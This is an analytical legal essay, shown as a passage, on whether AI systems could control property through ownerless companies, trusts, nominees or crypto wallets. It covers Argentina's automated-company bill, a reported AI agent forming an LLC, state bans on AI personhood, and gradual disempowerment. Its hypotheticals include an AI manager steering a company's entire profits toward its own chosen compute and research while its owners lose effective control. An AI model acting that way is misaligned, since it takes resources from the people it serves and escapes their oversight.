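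Property without a human owner is already common. California, for example, allows a nonprofit corporation to have no members, in which case its directors choose their own successors. The difference is that these directors are human. LoPucki argues that a program could lawfully have exclusive control of most types of company in most countries, and that a company could move if its home country tightened the law. (The UK is an exception, since every company there needs at least one human director.)

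Founders might give up ownership for various reasons. A donor could trust a program more than a charity's managers to follow instructions, or a business could create a company to promote its products. A founder could also program the company to send them its spare cash. If Priya received $1,000 a month this way, she would have the benefit without title or control, and probably no right to sue if the payments stopped. Knobel's proposed definition of a beneficial owner would include her.

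LoPucki expects criminals to gain most from companies with no human owner. Nobody can imprison a program, and customers would see only a company's name, not that they were dealing with a program. He doubts that governments would stop this, because they compete to sell company registrations and strict rules drive business away. The UK has tightened its rules despite this competition by introducing identity checks. But the United States has exempted its own companies from reporting their owners, and Delaware officials see AI-run companies as a new source of revenue.

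Argentina's government has made a similar pitch. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, spoke of a country with 50 million Argentines and 500 million AI agents that would produce for the whole world and pay their taxes in Argentina, according to El Cronista.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentine law currently requires a company's members to be humans or legal persons that humans represent, and most types of company need at least two members. On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 companies law.

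*Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval, explains that the bill would let a company do business through AI agents or autonomous algorithms without any employees. Such a company would have to include "Automated" in its name. This would be a way of running a company rather than a separate legal form.

Articles 258 to 265 of the bill create a separate form, based on the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). People hold digital tokens in a DAO, which carries out its rules through software on a blockchain, a record that many computers share. Some DAOs let token holders vote on decisions, while others leave decisions to the software. Under the bill, a DAO's tokens would represent shares in a registered company.

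Milei promoted the plan in the Financial Times on 3 June, writing that "human shareholders may participate, but are not required" (quoted in The Nerve). The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) took this to mean that a company could have no shareholders at all.

The legal commentary suggests that the bill does not go that far. Marval describes automated companies as having no employees, which is different from having no owners. The bill would let any type of company have a single member, but that member is still an owner. A DAO could transfer its tokens only to holders it had already identified, and would have to dissolve if someone changed its software to remove those checks. Milei's wording could just mean that all of a company's shareholders may be other companies.

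A human owner could still be hard to find. Marval notes that the bill would let one single-member company own another, so a founder could build a long chain. The chain would have to end with a human or an ownerless body such as a foundation, or form a loop like Priya's. Whether a loop would be lawful depends on how Argentina treats companies that own each other's shares.

### Which humans the bill requires

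The DAO is supposed to be the more autonomous option, but the bill is clearer about which humans it needs:

| Human | Role in the DAO | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator or representative | Manages the company and signs whatever needs a human signature | Liable for deliberate harm, abuse of power, or breaking the law or the company's rules |
| Promoter | Signs the founding document and sets up the company | Personally liable for obligations made during formation, but released once the company is properly registered |
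| Compliance officer | One of the representatives, required where the company must register under anti-money-laundering rules | Responsible for seeing that the company follows those rules |

The promoter's unlimited liability, which The Next Web emphasises, offers little protection to later creditors. If the promoter orders $30,000 of equipment before registration, the supplier can pursue the promoter for the money until the company is registered. A customer harmed by the software a year later could normally claim only against the company's assets, unless an administrator had also done something wrong.

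It was less clear who would be responsible for an automated company. According to Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026), the most delicate legal problem is how to establish intention, liability and proof when a business no longer has human operators. The Next Web cites legal commentary that a director who configures or supervises an AI system would remain responsible for it. This would help an injured customer only if the company had such a director.

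### What Congress has done

Sturzenegger defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June and said there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The proposal drew objections about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The debate stalled until the governing party revived it on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

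The government soon agreed to change the bill so that every automated company would have someone responsible for it, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported on 20 August. The newspaper concluded that this ruled out companies with no human participation.

That conclusion may be premature. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, spoke of "physical" responsible persons, meaning humans, but also said that the management body should include at least a legal person able to control the automated systems. If a company can fill this role, one automated company might supervise another, so the final wording matters. The committee was still hearing from experts in August, and no vote has been reported in either chamber since.

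### The rival bill

Marcela Pagano, a member of the Chamber of Deputies, has proposed a bill that would allow automated companies but require a human in each one. The Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* sums up her aim as letting companies form in 24 hours without allowing "phantom companies".

Under article 21, every automated company must have a responsible human who lives in Argentina. This person answers for the system's lawful operation and for the company's tax, employment and consumer protection obligations. If the post stays vacant for more than 30 days, the company's limited liability is suspended for debts that arise during the vacancy.

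Suppose the responsible human resigns on 1 March, the company buys $80,000 of servers on credit on 20 March, and nobody fills the post until May. Any administrators and shareholders who tolerated the vacancy would be personally liable for the $80,000. That liability gives them a good reason to find a replacement, but it would not work on a company like Priya's, which has no human shareholders or administrators.

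Pagano's bill tries to prevent that situation by requiring companies to identify their human owners, including anyone who holds more than 10% of the capital or votes or has effective control. Companies must trace ownership through trusts and chains of companies. If a DAO operates anonymously, the people who in fact govern its software or benefit from it would have unlimited liability. Larger or riskier automated companies would also need insurance, which Delaware's draft leaves optional.

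The bill makes the responsible human liable for the AI system but doesn't expressly give that person the power to stop it. Bullrich's proposal would require someone able to control the system, though perhaps not a human. A law requiring a human who is both liable for the system and able to control it would protect the public better than either.

### Milei's dispute with Harari and Suleyman

In his Financial Times column, Milei called limited liability a precondition for AI-run companies. He compared the plan to the creation of the Dutch East India Company in 1602 and wanted Buenos Aires to be for AI what Amsterdam was "for the age of sail", according to RealClearWorld's *Milei’s AI Gamble* (2026).

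The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper on 8 June. According to the Buenos Aires Times (2026), he warned that legal status would give AI agents "a master key" to financial, economic and political systems. He thought they would become expert at finding legal loopholes and might donate to political campaigns. La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa de crear empresas* (2026) quotes his argument that a human chief executive fears prison as well as bankruptcy, while an AI chief executive would fear only bankruptcy and might do anything to avoid it.

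Harari also used Milei's historical comparison to argue against him. In 1619 the Dutch East India Company burned the port of Jayakarta, in what is now Indonesia, and built the colonial city of Batavia in its place. Harari warned that Buenos Aires could become a new Batavia, ruled by companies that no human runs.

Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, agreed with Harari. According to The Next Web, he thinks an AI agent deserves no more legal standing than a laptop, and that developers should resist any illusion that AI systems are like persons.

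Milei published a full reply on 18 June in the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued mainly that a company has assets that an injured person can claim. If AI-run businesses are riskier than others, he wrote, there is more reason to make them form companies. A court could then seize a company's assets or dissolve it. He added that the Dutch East India Company could wage war and govern territory only because a state had given it those powers.

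Milei is right about the Dutch company. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez make the same argument about assets for Delaware's draft, and in both cases its weakness is that it depends on how much money the company holds. Someone cheated by Priya's program could sue an LLC with $50,000, but would gain little if the program had already moved the money.

Milei also saw a contradiction in Harari's argument. If bankruptcy is like death for an AI system, he reasoned, the system should be more careful than a human executive. This may be true of a healthy company, but not of a failing one. Suppose a company has $100,000 and owes $150,000. If it closes now, its creditors get $100,000. It could instead make a bet with a one-in-five chance of turning the money into $300,000 and a four-in-five chance of losing it all. The creditors would recover only $30,000 on average, but the bet is the company's only chance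 of survival. Human managers face the same temptation, and the threat of personal punishment helps restrain them. Neither Milei nor Harari gives evidence that an AI system would fear bankruptcy.

Suleyman's objection applies more directly to Milei's rhetoric than to the bill, under which the company would be a legal person and the AI system its tool. That distinction matters less if the company has no human owner because, as LoPucki points out, a program that controls a company can exercise the company's rights as if they were its own.

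### A signatory in place of an owner

If a company can in effect own itself, an AI system does not need a human to hold title for it, because the company can hold title to the assets. The AI system still has no legal right to the income, but no human has one either, so it can spend the money on its own goals without taking it from anyone.

Requiring a human in the company would not necessarily change this. Suppose Argentina adopts the government's amended bill, and an automated company with no human shareholder pays Diego, an accountant, $500 a month to be its responsible person. If the company earns $20,000 a month, his pay is 2.5% of its income. He receives it for his work and has no claim to the rest. Unlike B, who holds the flat for C, Diego does not have title to anything.

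Diego may still have some power. If the company needs his signature to sell a building, he can refuse to sign, or perhaps sign a sale that the AI system had not approved. But if he cannot inspect the system's decisions or switch it off, the law can hold him responsible for the company without putting a human in control of it.

### The five questions

The table compares Priya's two companies with the company that employs Diego, assuming that courts accept both arrangements.

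| Question | Priya's companies after she leaves | Diego's company |
|---|---|---|
| Whose name is on the record? | The companies own the assets, and each is the other's only member | The company owns the assets, another company owns its shares, and Diego is the responsible person |
| Who gives binding instructions? | The program, under the operating agreements | The AI system runs the business, but Diego may be able to refuse to sign |
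| Who takes the income and the capital? | No human has a right to either; the program decides how to spend the money | The shareholder company has the right to any dividends; Diego receives only his fee |
| Who can enforce the arrangement or replace the title holder? | No human inside the companies; creditors or the state would have to go to court | The shareholder company, the authorities and creditors, through the courts |
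| Who answers for the debts? | The companies, and Priya for any wrongdoing of her own | The company, and Diego as far as the final law makes him liable |

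## Whether a person could hold property for an AI system

In Priya's and Diego's cases, a company owns the assets that the AI system manages. Under the simpler medieval method, a human would take the title and promise to use the property as the AI system directs. A court would probably not enforce that promise as an ordinary trust, because an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot be a beneficiary. However, people can leave money in trust for a horse or a grave, though neither is a legal person.

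### The beneficiary principle

Ann Cracherode left the rest of her estate to the Bishop of Durham, to spend on "objects of benevolence and liberality" that he approved of. Her next of kin challenged the gift and won in *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804). The judge, Sir William Grant, accepted that a court could supervise a trust for charity, which the Attorney General can enforce. But benevolence and liberality cover more than charity, and no particular person had a right to the money. Grant said there must be somebody "in whose favour the court can decree performance".

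Lawyers call this the beneficiary principle. Grant based it on the view that a trustee whom no court can control is not really a trustee. In his words, "an uncontrollable power of disposition would be ownership, and not trust".

When a trust fails in this way, the property normally returns to whoever provided it, or to that person's estate, under what lawyers call a resulting trust. The trustee cannot keep it. The bishop therefore held the money for Cracherode's relatives. If someone today gave $50,000 to a trustee "for the AI agent that runs my shop", the agent could not enforce the gift, and the trustee would probably have to give the money back.

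### Trusts for animals and other purposes

English courts accept a few private trusts that have no beneficiary, mainly for particular animals and for graves. In *Pettingall v Pettingall* (1842), a man left his executor £50 a year to look after a favourite black mare. The executor could keep whatever he did not spend on her, but other people with an interest in the estate could go to court if he neglected her. The mare benefited from the money but had no beneficial interest in it, because she had no right she could enforce.

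These trusts usually last no more than 21 years, and nobody can force an unwilling trustee to carry them out. The people who would inherit the money can only stop the trustee from spending it on something else. In 1959 the Court of Appeal refused to add to the list of exceptions, so an English court is unlikely to add AI systems.

American law is more permissive. The model Uniform Trust Code allows a trust for an animal to last for the animal's life, and one for another non-charitable purpose to last for 21 years. Some states allow longer terms. The person who sets up the trust can name a human to enforce it, and a court can appoint one if they do not. A court can also remove money from the trust if it exceeds what the purpose requires.

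Under a special regime that began in 1997, the Cayman Islands completely separate the power to enforce a trust from the benefit of it. Only a named enforcer can sue the trustee, even if the trust has human beneficiaries.

### Crawford's argument about enforcement

These exceptions make more sense if the beneficiary principle is about who can sue, as the law professor Bridget Crawford argues in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (2026). In her account, the principle ensured that someone with a legal claim was watching the trustee, and it never expressed a general theory that property should help humans flourish. She thinks existing law most likely permits a trust to maintain an AI companion in perpetuity, which she treats as the limiting case of a purpose trust.

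Grant's judgment supports this reading, since he objected to the bishop's unsupervised power, not to the possibility that the money might benefit nobody. If Crawford is right, an AI system cannot be a beneficiary because it cannot sue, and a legislature could change that.

Crawford is critical of the spread of purpose trusts, arguing that they put the wishes of the person who set up the trust ahead of people with rights of their own, and leave trustees with more discretion. She would give these trusts a different name and impose stricter duties on their trustees. She also wants more oversight, time limits and a cap on how much property the trusts can tie up.

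### Maintaining an AI system and obeying one

Suppose Hannah leaves $200,000 to keep her AI companion running after she dies, in a state that follows the model code. She names her friend Iris as the enforcer, so Iris can sue if the trustee stops paying the bills. At $500 a month, the companion would cost $126,000 over 21 years, so a court might send the other $74,000 to Hannah's heirs.

But Iris probably could not make the company behind the companion keep offering it. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (Cheong, 2026) points out that the company supplies the model and can alter or end the companion. OpenAI retired its 4o model in 2026 despite a backlash from users, some of whom regarded it as a partner. The trustee could avoid this risk by buying a computer and running a model that anyone can download.

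The companion has no power to direct Hannah's trustee, just as the mare had none over Pettingall's executor. If the companion asks for a faster server or a gift to a stranger, the trustee can ignore the request.

Hannah could try to give the companion more power by telling the trustee to pay any computing bill that the companion approves. The companion's approval would then be a fact that triggers the trustee's duty to pay, as a share price might be, and Iris could sue if the trustee ignored it. No court is known to have ruled on such a clause. A clause telling the trustee to spend the money on anything the companion chose would be much harder to defend, because the trust's purpose would be no more definite than that of Cracherode's trust.

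### Who could sue for the $1 million?

Suppose Lena sets up an AI agent that finds security flaws in companies' software and reports them for rewards. It earns $1 million. The agent asks Omar to receive the money in his bank account and hold it for the agent, and he agrees in writing. A month later the agent asks him to pay for some computing power, and Omar replies that he is keeping the money.

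If the AI agent sued Omar, a court would dismiss the claim because the agent is not a legal person. Omar's written promise is not a contract, because there is no other party to it.

Lena has the best claim. The law would normally treat the agent as her tool, so the rewards were probably hers as soon as the companies paid them, and Omar would hold the money for her. Even if she had approved the arrangement and wanted the agent to have the money, the trust would fail and the money would return to her. A successful lawsuit would punish Omar's dishonesty, but Lena could spend the $1 million on herself and the agent would get nothing.

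The companies that paid the rewards got the reports they wanted, so they have no claim unless the agent deceived them. The developer of the underlying AI model would need a contract entitling it to a share.

Iris could not help either if the agent had asked Omar to name her as an enforcer, because only the owner of property can put it in trust, and the agent was not the owner. Lena could name Iris as enforcer and give Omar the $1 million to maintain the agent, but a court could still return whatever the agent did not need.

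If Lena has died, her estate has the claim. If nobody can discover who set up the agent, Omar may keep most of the money because no one with a better right comes forward. Omar therefore runs less risk in cheating an agent that conceals its origins well. The tax authorities would still want their share, and the state might claim the rest as unclaimed property.

### The agent and the medieval beneficiary

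Uses spread for decades before Chancery regularly enforced them, so an unenforceable promise can still be useful. Robert reduced the risk of a broken promise by choosing friends, appointing several of them and staying on the land. The AI agent would have to rely more on money.

Suppose an AI system pays Omar $2,000 a month to hold money for it. If he holds the whole $1 million, he could steal the equivalent of more than 41 years of fees. If he never holds more than $10,000, he could steal only five months' worth, and he would lose the job. But protecting the full $1 million this way would take 100 people, whose fees of $200,000 a month would use up the fund in five months. Fees can therefore protect a stream of payments passing through Omar's account much more easily than a large sum that stays there.

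The agent also lacks the legal personhood that eventually let landowners solve this problem. The common law gave Messynden no remedy against his feoffees, but he could petition the Chancellor because the courts recognised him as a person. A judge who sympathised with the agent would first have to decide that it could bring a claim.

### Keys, passwords and companies

The agent may not need Omar if the companies pay the rewards in cryptocurrency. Anyone who has a crypto wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend what is in the wallet. If only the agent has the key, Lena probably still owns the money but cannot spend it. A court could not usefully order her to hand over a key she has never seen.

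The agent's control would still depend on humans. Whoever runs its servers can switch them off or search them for the key, and the issuer of a stablecoin can usually freeze the coins in a particular wallet.

A password to a bank account offers much less protection, because banks identify the humans behind their accounts. If the agent had the password to Omar's account, Omar could prove who he was and have the bank change the password. Bayern has suggested that banks could instead let anyone with the right passcode use an account, with no person's name attached.

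A company can give an AI agent more conventional access to the financial system, but the existing products require an identified human. A listing on ClawHub, a catalogue of add-ons for AI agents, offers a Wyoming LLC with a tax number and a bank account. The agent runs the business, while a human "sponsor" is its legal owner and proves their identity. ClawHub flags the listing as suspicious. According to Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude*, an agent can handle nearly all the paperwork for a new company, but the founder must verify their identity and can revoke the agent's authority with one click.

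A post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2019) suggests that this human owner may matter little, because one cooperative person is enough to put software in charge of an LLC and a contract could stop that person from changing the operating agreement. This describes well how the business might run from day to day. But, as with Nadia Holdings' promises, the contract would restrain the owner only if another human or company could enforce it.

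### What Manfred did

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company without direct instruction. JBizNews reported that ClawBank cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio. ClawBank also announced that Manfred had obtained an employer identification number (a federal tax number) and had an insured bank account and a crypto wallet.

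Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, said that to the company's knowledge no AI agent had done this before (Griffin, 2026, *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*). Manfred's account on X posted, "I do not need permission to exist" (quoted in da Costa, *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*).

The law did require a person to be involved. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16* (2021) requires "one or more persons" to execute an LLC's founding document, and *Section 1706.01* (2021) defines a member as a person. To get an EIN, the company had to name a "responsible party". The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* explains that this party cannot be a nominee and must be an individual who owns or controls the company and manages its funds, directly or indirectly.

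BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a post by a blockchain services firm, states that no human signed the founding documents. But it also recognises that either ClawBank named a human to the IRS, in which case Manfred was not the official controller, or the application was inaccurate. (The post also worries about reporting under the Corporate Transparency Act, although FinCEN had exempted American companies more than a year earlier.)

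None of these accounts names the LLC's legal owner. *An AI Just Got a Bank Account*, a personal blog post by Rentier Digital, says Conder signed as "legal guarantor", but it cites no document, and a guarantor is not necessarily an owner. The most likely owner is Conder or a company he controls.

If so, Manfred completed the paperwork for a human's company. This is good evidence that an AI agent can deal with company registries and banks, assuming ClawBank described the process accurately, but poor evidence that a human was holding property for Manfred. Conder would have something close to bare title only if he could neither stop the agent nor take the money out, and a developer can normally do both.

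### AI systems whose owner nobody can find

An agent like Lena's could keep running long after she had died or disappeared. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, would assign such systems a new owner. If someone can trace the system to its creator, the creator would own it and what it produces, much as the owner of a cow owns its calves. If the creator is unknown but only one person or firm uses the server the system runs on, that person or firm would own it.

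Fagan would give ownership of software on a large cloud provider's servers to the first person who gains decrypted access to it and takes custody. If doing so would cost more than the software is worth, a government or charity could offer a bounty.

Fagan is mainly concerned about tax. Suppose two identical programs each make a profit of $1 million a year, and an American company owns one while nobody owns the other. The company would pay $210,000 in federal tax, while the ownerless program might pay nothing and could undercut the company. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Fagan discusses, foresaw people programming an AI system to serve them and then renouncing ownership to avoid the tax.

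Fagan's rules would reduce this advantage, but they would also reward people for breaking into software that they believed, sometimes wrongly, to be ownerless. A public notice and a waiting period would give Lena a chance to object before a stranger took her agent.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, would instead make the AI system itself answerable for harm it causes. They compare it to a ship, which a court can arrest and sell to pay a claim for damage when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court could similarly seize an AI system's money or stop its software. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can assign separately, so an AI system could be liable for harm without having the right to sue.

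### State laws against AI personhood

Some American states have passed laws ruling out AI personhood. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho enacted such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law bars governmental entities from granting legal personhood to, or recognising it in, artificial intelligence, land, bodies of water, plants and animals.

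Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would", according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*. Tennessee's legislature passed a bill that excludes AI from the state's definition of a natural person, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it, but The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June.

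According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced, would prevent an AI system from owning property, bearing liability, leading a business or marrying. The bill's definition of AI, quoted in the blog post *Ohio House Bill 469*, covers any system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", including problem solving, which seems broad enough to include a chess program. The bill was pending in June 2026 and will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of the year.

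Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in September to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to shield themselves from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

These laws would not change the result of Omar's case today, because the agent could not sue him in any state. Their main effect is to stop judges and officials from recognising AI systems gradually, as Chancery did with beneficiaries. The Regulatory Review objects that they close the question permanently, but a later legislature could repeal them.

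An *Open Letter to Ohio House Reps* raises the separate concern that nobody can sue an AI system that is not a person, even when the human who deployed it is anonymous or dead. The concern is reasonable, but it does not require making the AI system a person. Courts can already seize a ship without giving it a right to own property, and a legislature could let them seize the money in an agent's wallet in the same way. Ohio's rule that AI cannot bear liability might be an obstacle.

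### Whether a ban would stop nominees

A law that bars AI systems from owning property does not affect an LLC or Omar, who is a person and can own $1 million. Ohio's bill would prevent an AI system from managing a company, which Delaware's draft allows, but it would not prevent a human director from following an AI system's advice on every decision.

A ban could therefore make nominees more attractive. The Statute of Mortmain had this effect on gifts to monasteries until Parliament extended it to feoffees in 1391. A state could similarly invalidate any agreement to hold property for an AI system and specify which human gets the property. It would still have to discover the agreement, which Omar and the agent would have no reason to publish.

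The ban would also make nominees such as Omar less trustworthy, because they would know that no court could ever recognise the agent's claim. An AI agent with a large sum to protect would do better to use a wallet or a company than to rely on Omar's promise. Legislators worried about AI systems controlling wealth should therefore give at least as much attention to wallet keys and company operating agreements as to personhood.

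### What could "benefit" mean for an AI system?

Under current law, no AI system has a beneficial interest in property, because a beneficial interest is an enforceable right and AI systems cannot hold such rights. An AI agent might still benefit in the everyday sense from money that keeps it running, buys it more computing power or advances its goals.

The last of these depends on whose goals they are. If Lena told her agent to spend its earnings on mosquito nets, it would be carrying out her wishes, so its role would be closer to a trustee's than a beneficiary's. Calling the agent a beneficiary makes more sense if it pursues a goal that no human gave it or wants.

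An AI system might also benefit as the mare did, by having a better life, but nobody knows whether this is possible. The Regulatory Review notes that Anthropic describes its own model's moral status as "deeply uncertain". Iris can enforce Hannah's trust whether or not the companion feels anything.

Even a court that wanted to give an AI system a beneficial interest would have to decide which system had it. Suppose someone copies Lena's agent, and both copies ask Omar for the $1 million. They have the same model and stored memories, so he has no way to choose between them. Updates cause a similar problem. Cheong explains that most AI companions store their memories outside the model, so a company could replace the model and keep the memories, or do the reverse.

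Leibo and colleagues think an AI system would need a fixed identity, perhaps an entry in a register or a cryptographic address. Omar could then pay whichever copy had the right key, but he would also have to pay a thief who had stolen it.

### The five questions

The table compares Hannah's trust with two ways of holding the $1 million that Lena's agent earned.

| Question | Hannah's trust for her companion | Omar's promise to the agent | A wallet only the agent can open |
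|---|---|---|---|
| Whose name is on the record? | The trustee's | Omar's | Nobody's; the public ledger shows only the wallet's address |
| Who gives binding instructions? | Nobody; the trustee follows the terms of the trust | Lena | Lena in law, but only the agent can make a payment |
| Who takes the income and the capital? | The trustee spends it on the companion, and Hannah's heirs take any surplus | Lena has the right to it, but Omar keeps it until she sues | Lena probably has the right to it, but the agent decides where it goes |
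| Who can enforce the arrangement or replace the title holder? | Iris | Nobody can enforce the promise to the agent; Lena can claim the money for herself | Lena would need help from whoever runs the servers or issues the coins |
| Who answers for the debts? | The trustee, who can normally recover from the fund | Lena for the tax on the rewards, and for any harm she caused through carelessness | The same, if anyone can find her |

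## Whether human owners could keep title and lose control

Omar agreed to hold money for an AI agent. A company's owners could end up in a similar position without agreeing to anything, if they came to depend on an AI system they could neither check nor replace. Their names would stay on the share register, and no trust deed, nominee agreement or new law would mark the change.

### Millidge's argument from the landed aristocracy

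The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that owning capital would not keep humans in charge of an economy run by AI systems. He was answering people who expect humans to live comfortably on the profits of AI companies they own. He compared these owners to Europe's landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power but lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years.

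1. New technology changes which capital is valuable. Factories and railways overtook farmland, and computing power or AI systems may overtake what people own today.
2. Owners cannot protect themselves by buying a little of everything. Index funds miss most young private companies, and some of the fastest-growing businesses need hardly any outside money.
3. Owners cannot capture all the value their capital creates. A landlord knew what a farm yielded and could set the rent to take nearly all the surplus. He knew much less about what a factory could earn on the same land, so the industrialist kept the difference. AI agents could build up funds of their own in the same way.
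4. Small losses compound. If the original owners lose 1% of their share in each round of growth, they have about half the economy after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks the real loss is usually more than 50% a round, which would leave them with less than an eighth after three.
5. Managers know far more about a business than its investors do, so ownership brings little control beyond preventing the worst abuses. AI managers would widen this gap.

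The first four premises are about how much of the world's wealth humans would own, so they do not lead to bare title. An earl whose estate shrank from a large part of the national wealth to a small one still collected his rents and could evict a tenant. The third and fourth premises also hold only if someone receives the value that owners lose. Industrialists could own factories, but an AI system has no enforceable right to property. Unless the law changes, the lost value would go to other humans, to companies without human owners, or into wallets that only an AI agent can open.

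Readers of Millidge's essay disagreed about the history. Some pointed out that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that kept their position and leaves out most of the old landowning class. Neither side had figures for what happened to a typical landowner. Cheap imported grain and inheritance taxes also hurt British landowners, so new forms of capital were only part of the cause of their decline. Millidge accepts that people could become much richer in absolute terms while their share of the economy fell.

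His fifth premise is the important one for legal title, because it doesn't require any property to change hands.

### Shareholders who own without directing

The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described a version of this problem in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance and judged that managers controlled 44% of them, which held 58% of the group's wealth. No shareholder in these companies owned enough to direct the business. Berle and Means called the shareholders' remaining interest "passive property". Shareholders received dividends when the managers chose to pay them, but had almost no say in how the company was run.

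Shareholders have nevertheless done well out of passive property in the 94 years since. A retired teacher can live on a pension fund without knowing how the companies in it set their prices. Owners who understand nothing about a business can still have a secure income from it because directors owe legal duties to their companies, auditors check the accounts, and boards dismiss chief executives who do badly. If managers waste money and the share price falls, an outsider can also buy up the shares and replace the managers.

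This is strong evidence against the idea that ignorant owners must lose their property. But the teacher's safety depends on whether someone else can judge and replace the managers. If an AI system ran the company, auditors and outside bidders would probably need AI systems to understand it. That might work well, since an owner could pay one developer's system to check another's. This check would fail if both systems had the same flaws, or if nobody could run the company without the system already in place.

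Human managers are also easier to control because they retire, fear prison, and are usually paid only a small part of the profits. An AI manager might want no pay, which would benefit the owners unless it wanted to spend the profits on something else.

### Whether the law would still protect owners

Millidge mostly takes property law as it is. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues raise a more basic doubt in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed them as workers, consumers, soldiers and taxpayers. As AI systems take over these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if no AI system ever plans to seize power. Owners depend on courts and officials to uphold their rights, so those rights could weaken too.

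Retirees are good evidence that people can keep property without working, since the state still protects their pensions. But that protection depends partly on retirees' votes and on younger people who pay the taxes and staff the courts, so retirees are weaker evidence about a society in which hardly anyone works.

In a 2026 dispute, the post *On Owning Galaxies* attacked the view that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies. It attributed this view to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, among others, and called it a failure of imagination because it assumes that property rights will survive the arrival of AI systems far more capable than humans.

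One reply to *On Owning Galaxies* argued that the survival of property is one of several possible outcomes. If AI systems turn out hostile to human interests, nobody will own anything. A system devoted to the good of humanity might redistribute all wealth, but companies have little reason to build one. They train their systems to follow a written specification, and a system that followed it faithfully might leave existing property rights alone.

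Another participant objected that executives and engineers write the specification, and that most shareholders would have no way to influence it while AI was advancing quickly. This objection is persuasive. A perfectly obedient AI system would keep humans in control, but those humans might not be the registered shareholders.

Some writers think AI systems would protect human property if they had property of their own. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi argues that AI systems with property would rely on the legal system, so they would not want to undermine it by robbing or killing humans. *The case for AI property rights* adds that each system would fear being the next victim. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a related case in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They want AI systems to be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm,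 because a long series of small, profitable trades would give humans and AI systems a reason to avoid conflict.

Fear of losing their own property next does not always stop others from allowing a seizure. Henry VIII seized the monasteries' land in the 1530s, and English property law carried on for everyone else. AI systems might likewise expect their own property to be safe if they took only from humans. Even if Assadi is right, his proposal protects humans from theft but does little for owners who depend on an AI manager.

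A reply to Millidge addresses that dependence more directly by supposing that the aristocrats of 1800 could have hired industrialists and workers wholly devoted to enriching them. Factories would then have caused them no trouble. AI systems trained to serve their owners could fill the same role, and the owners would then keep the benefit of their property even if they understood none of the decisions. Like the beneficiaries of an honest and skilful trustee, they would have much more than bare title. But owners who cannot check a system's decisions may not be able to tell whether it is serving them.

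### A company whose owners stop deciding

Suppose three siblings each own a third of Fenwick Cold Storage, an English company that stores frozen food for supermarkets. They are also its only directors.

At first, the three siblings who own Fenwick receive about ten recommendations a month from an AI system on large decisions, such as which warehouse to extend. They know the trade and reject two or three. Fenwick makes £1.2 million a year and pays out half, so each sibling receives £200,000. They could cancel the AI system with a month's notice and go back to running the business themselves.

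Five years later Fenwick has 14 warehouses, and the AI system makes 2,000 proposals a week, many of them about when to buy electricity for the freezers. If the three siblings divided the proposals and each spent 40 hours a week reviewing them, they would have 3.6 minutes for each one. They cannot reproduce the forecasts behind the proposals, and they lost money the few times they overruled the system. They now approve everything. Profits have risen to £3 million, and each sibling receives £300,000.

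Legally, the siblings have the same powers as before. They can no longer direct the business in any useful sense, but they can still replace the system that does. A rival supplier could take over in two months for £400,000. Their position resembles that of the shareholders Berle and Means described, although three people who own a whole company can act together much more easily than thousands of strangers.

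(They may also be breaking the law. British directors have a duty to exercise independent judgment, which is hard to reconcile with approving 2,000 proposals a week unread. But the company would normally have to bring the claim, and the siblings own the company. The duty would matter mainly if Fenwick failed and a liquidator looked for someone to sue.)

After twelve years Fenwick makes £10 million a year. The AI system proposes to spend all of it on computing power and research projects it has chosen. The siblings approve this, as they approve everything else it proposes, and receive no dividends. No human understands the software that controls the freezers. A replacement would take a year to build, and by then the food would have spoiled and the supermarkets would have left.

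### When the title becomes bare

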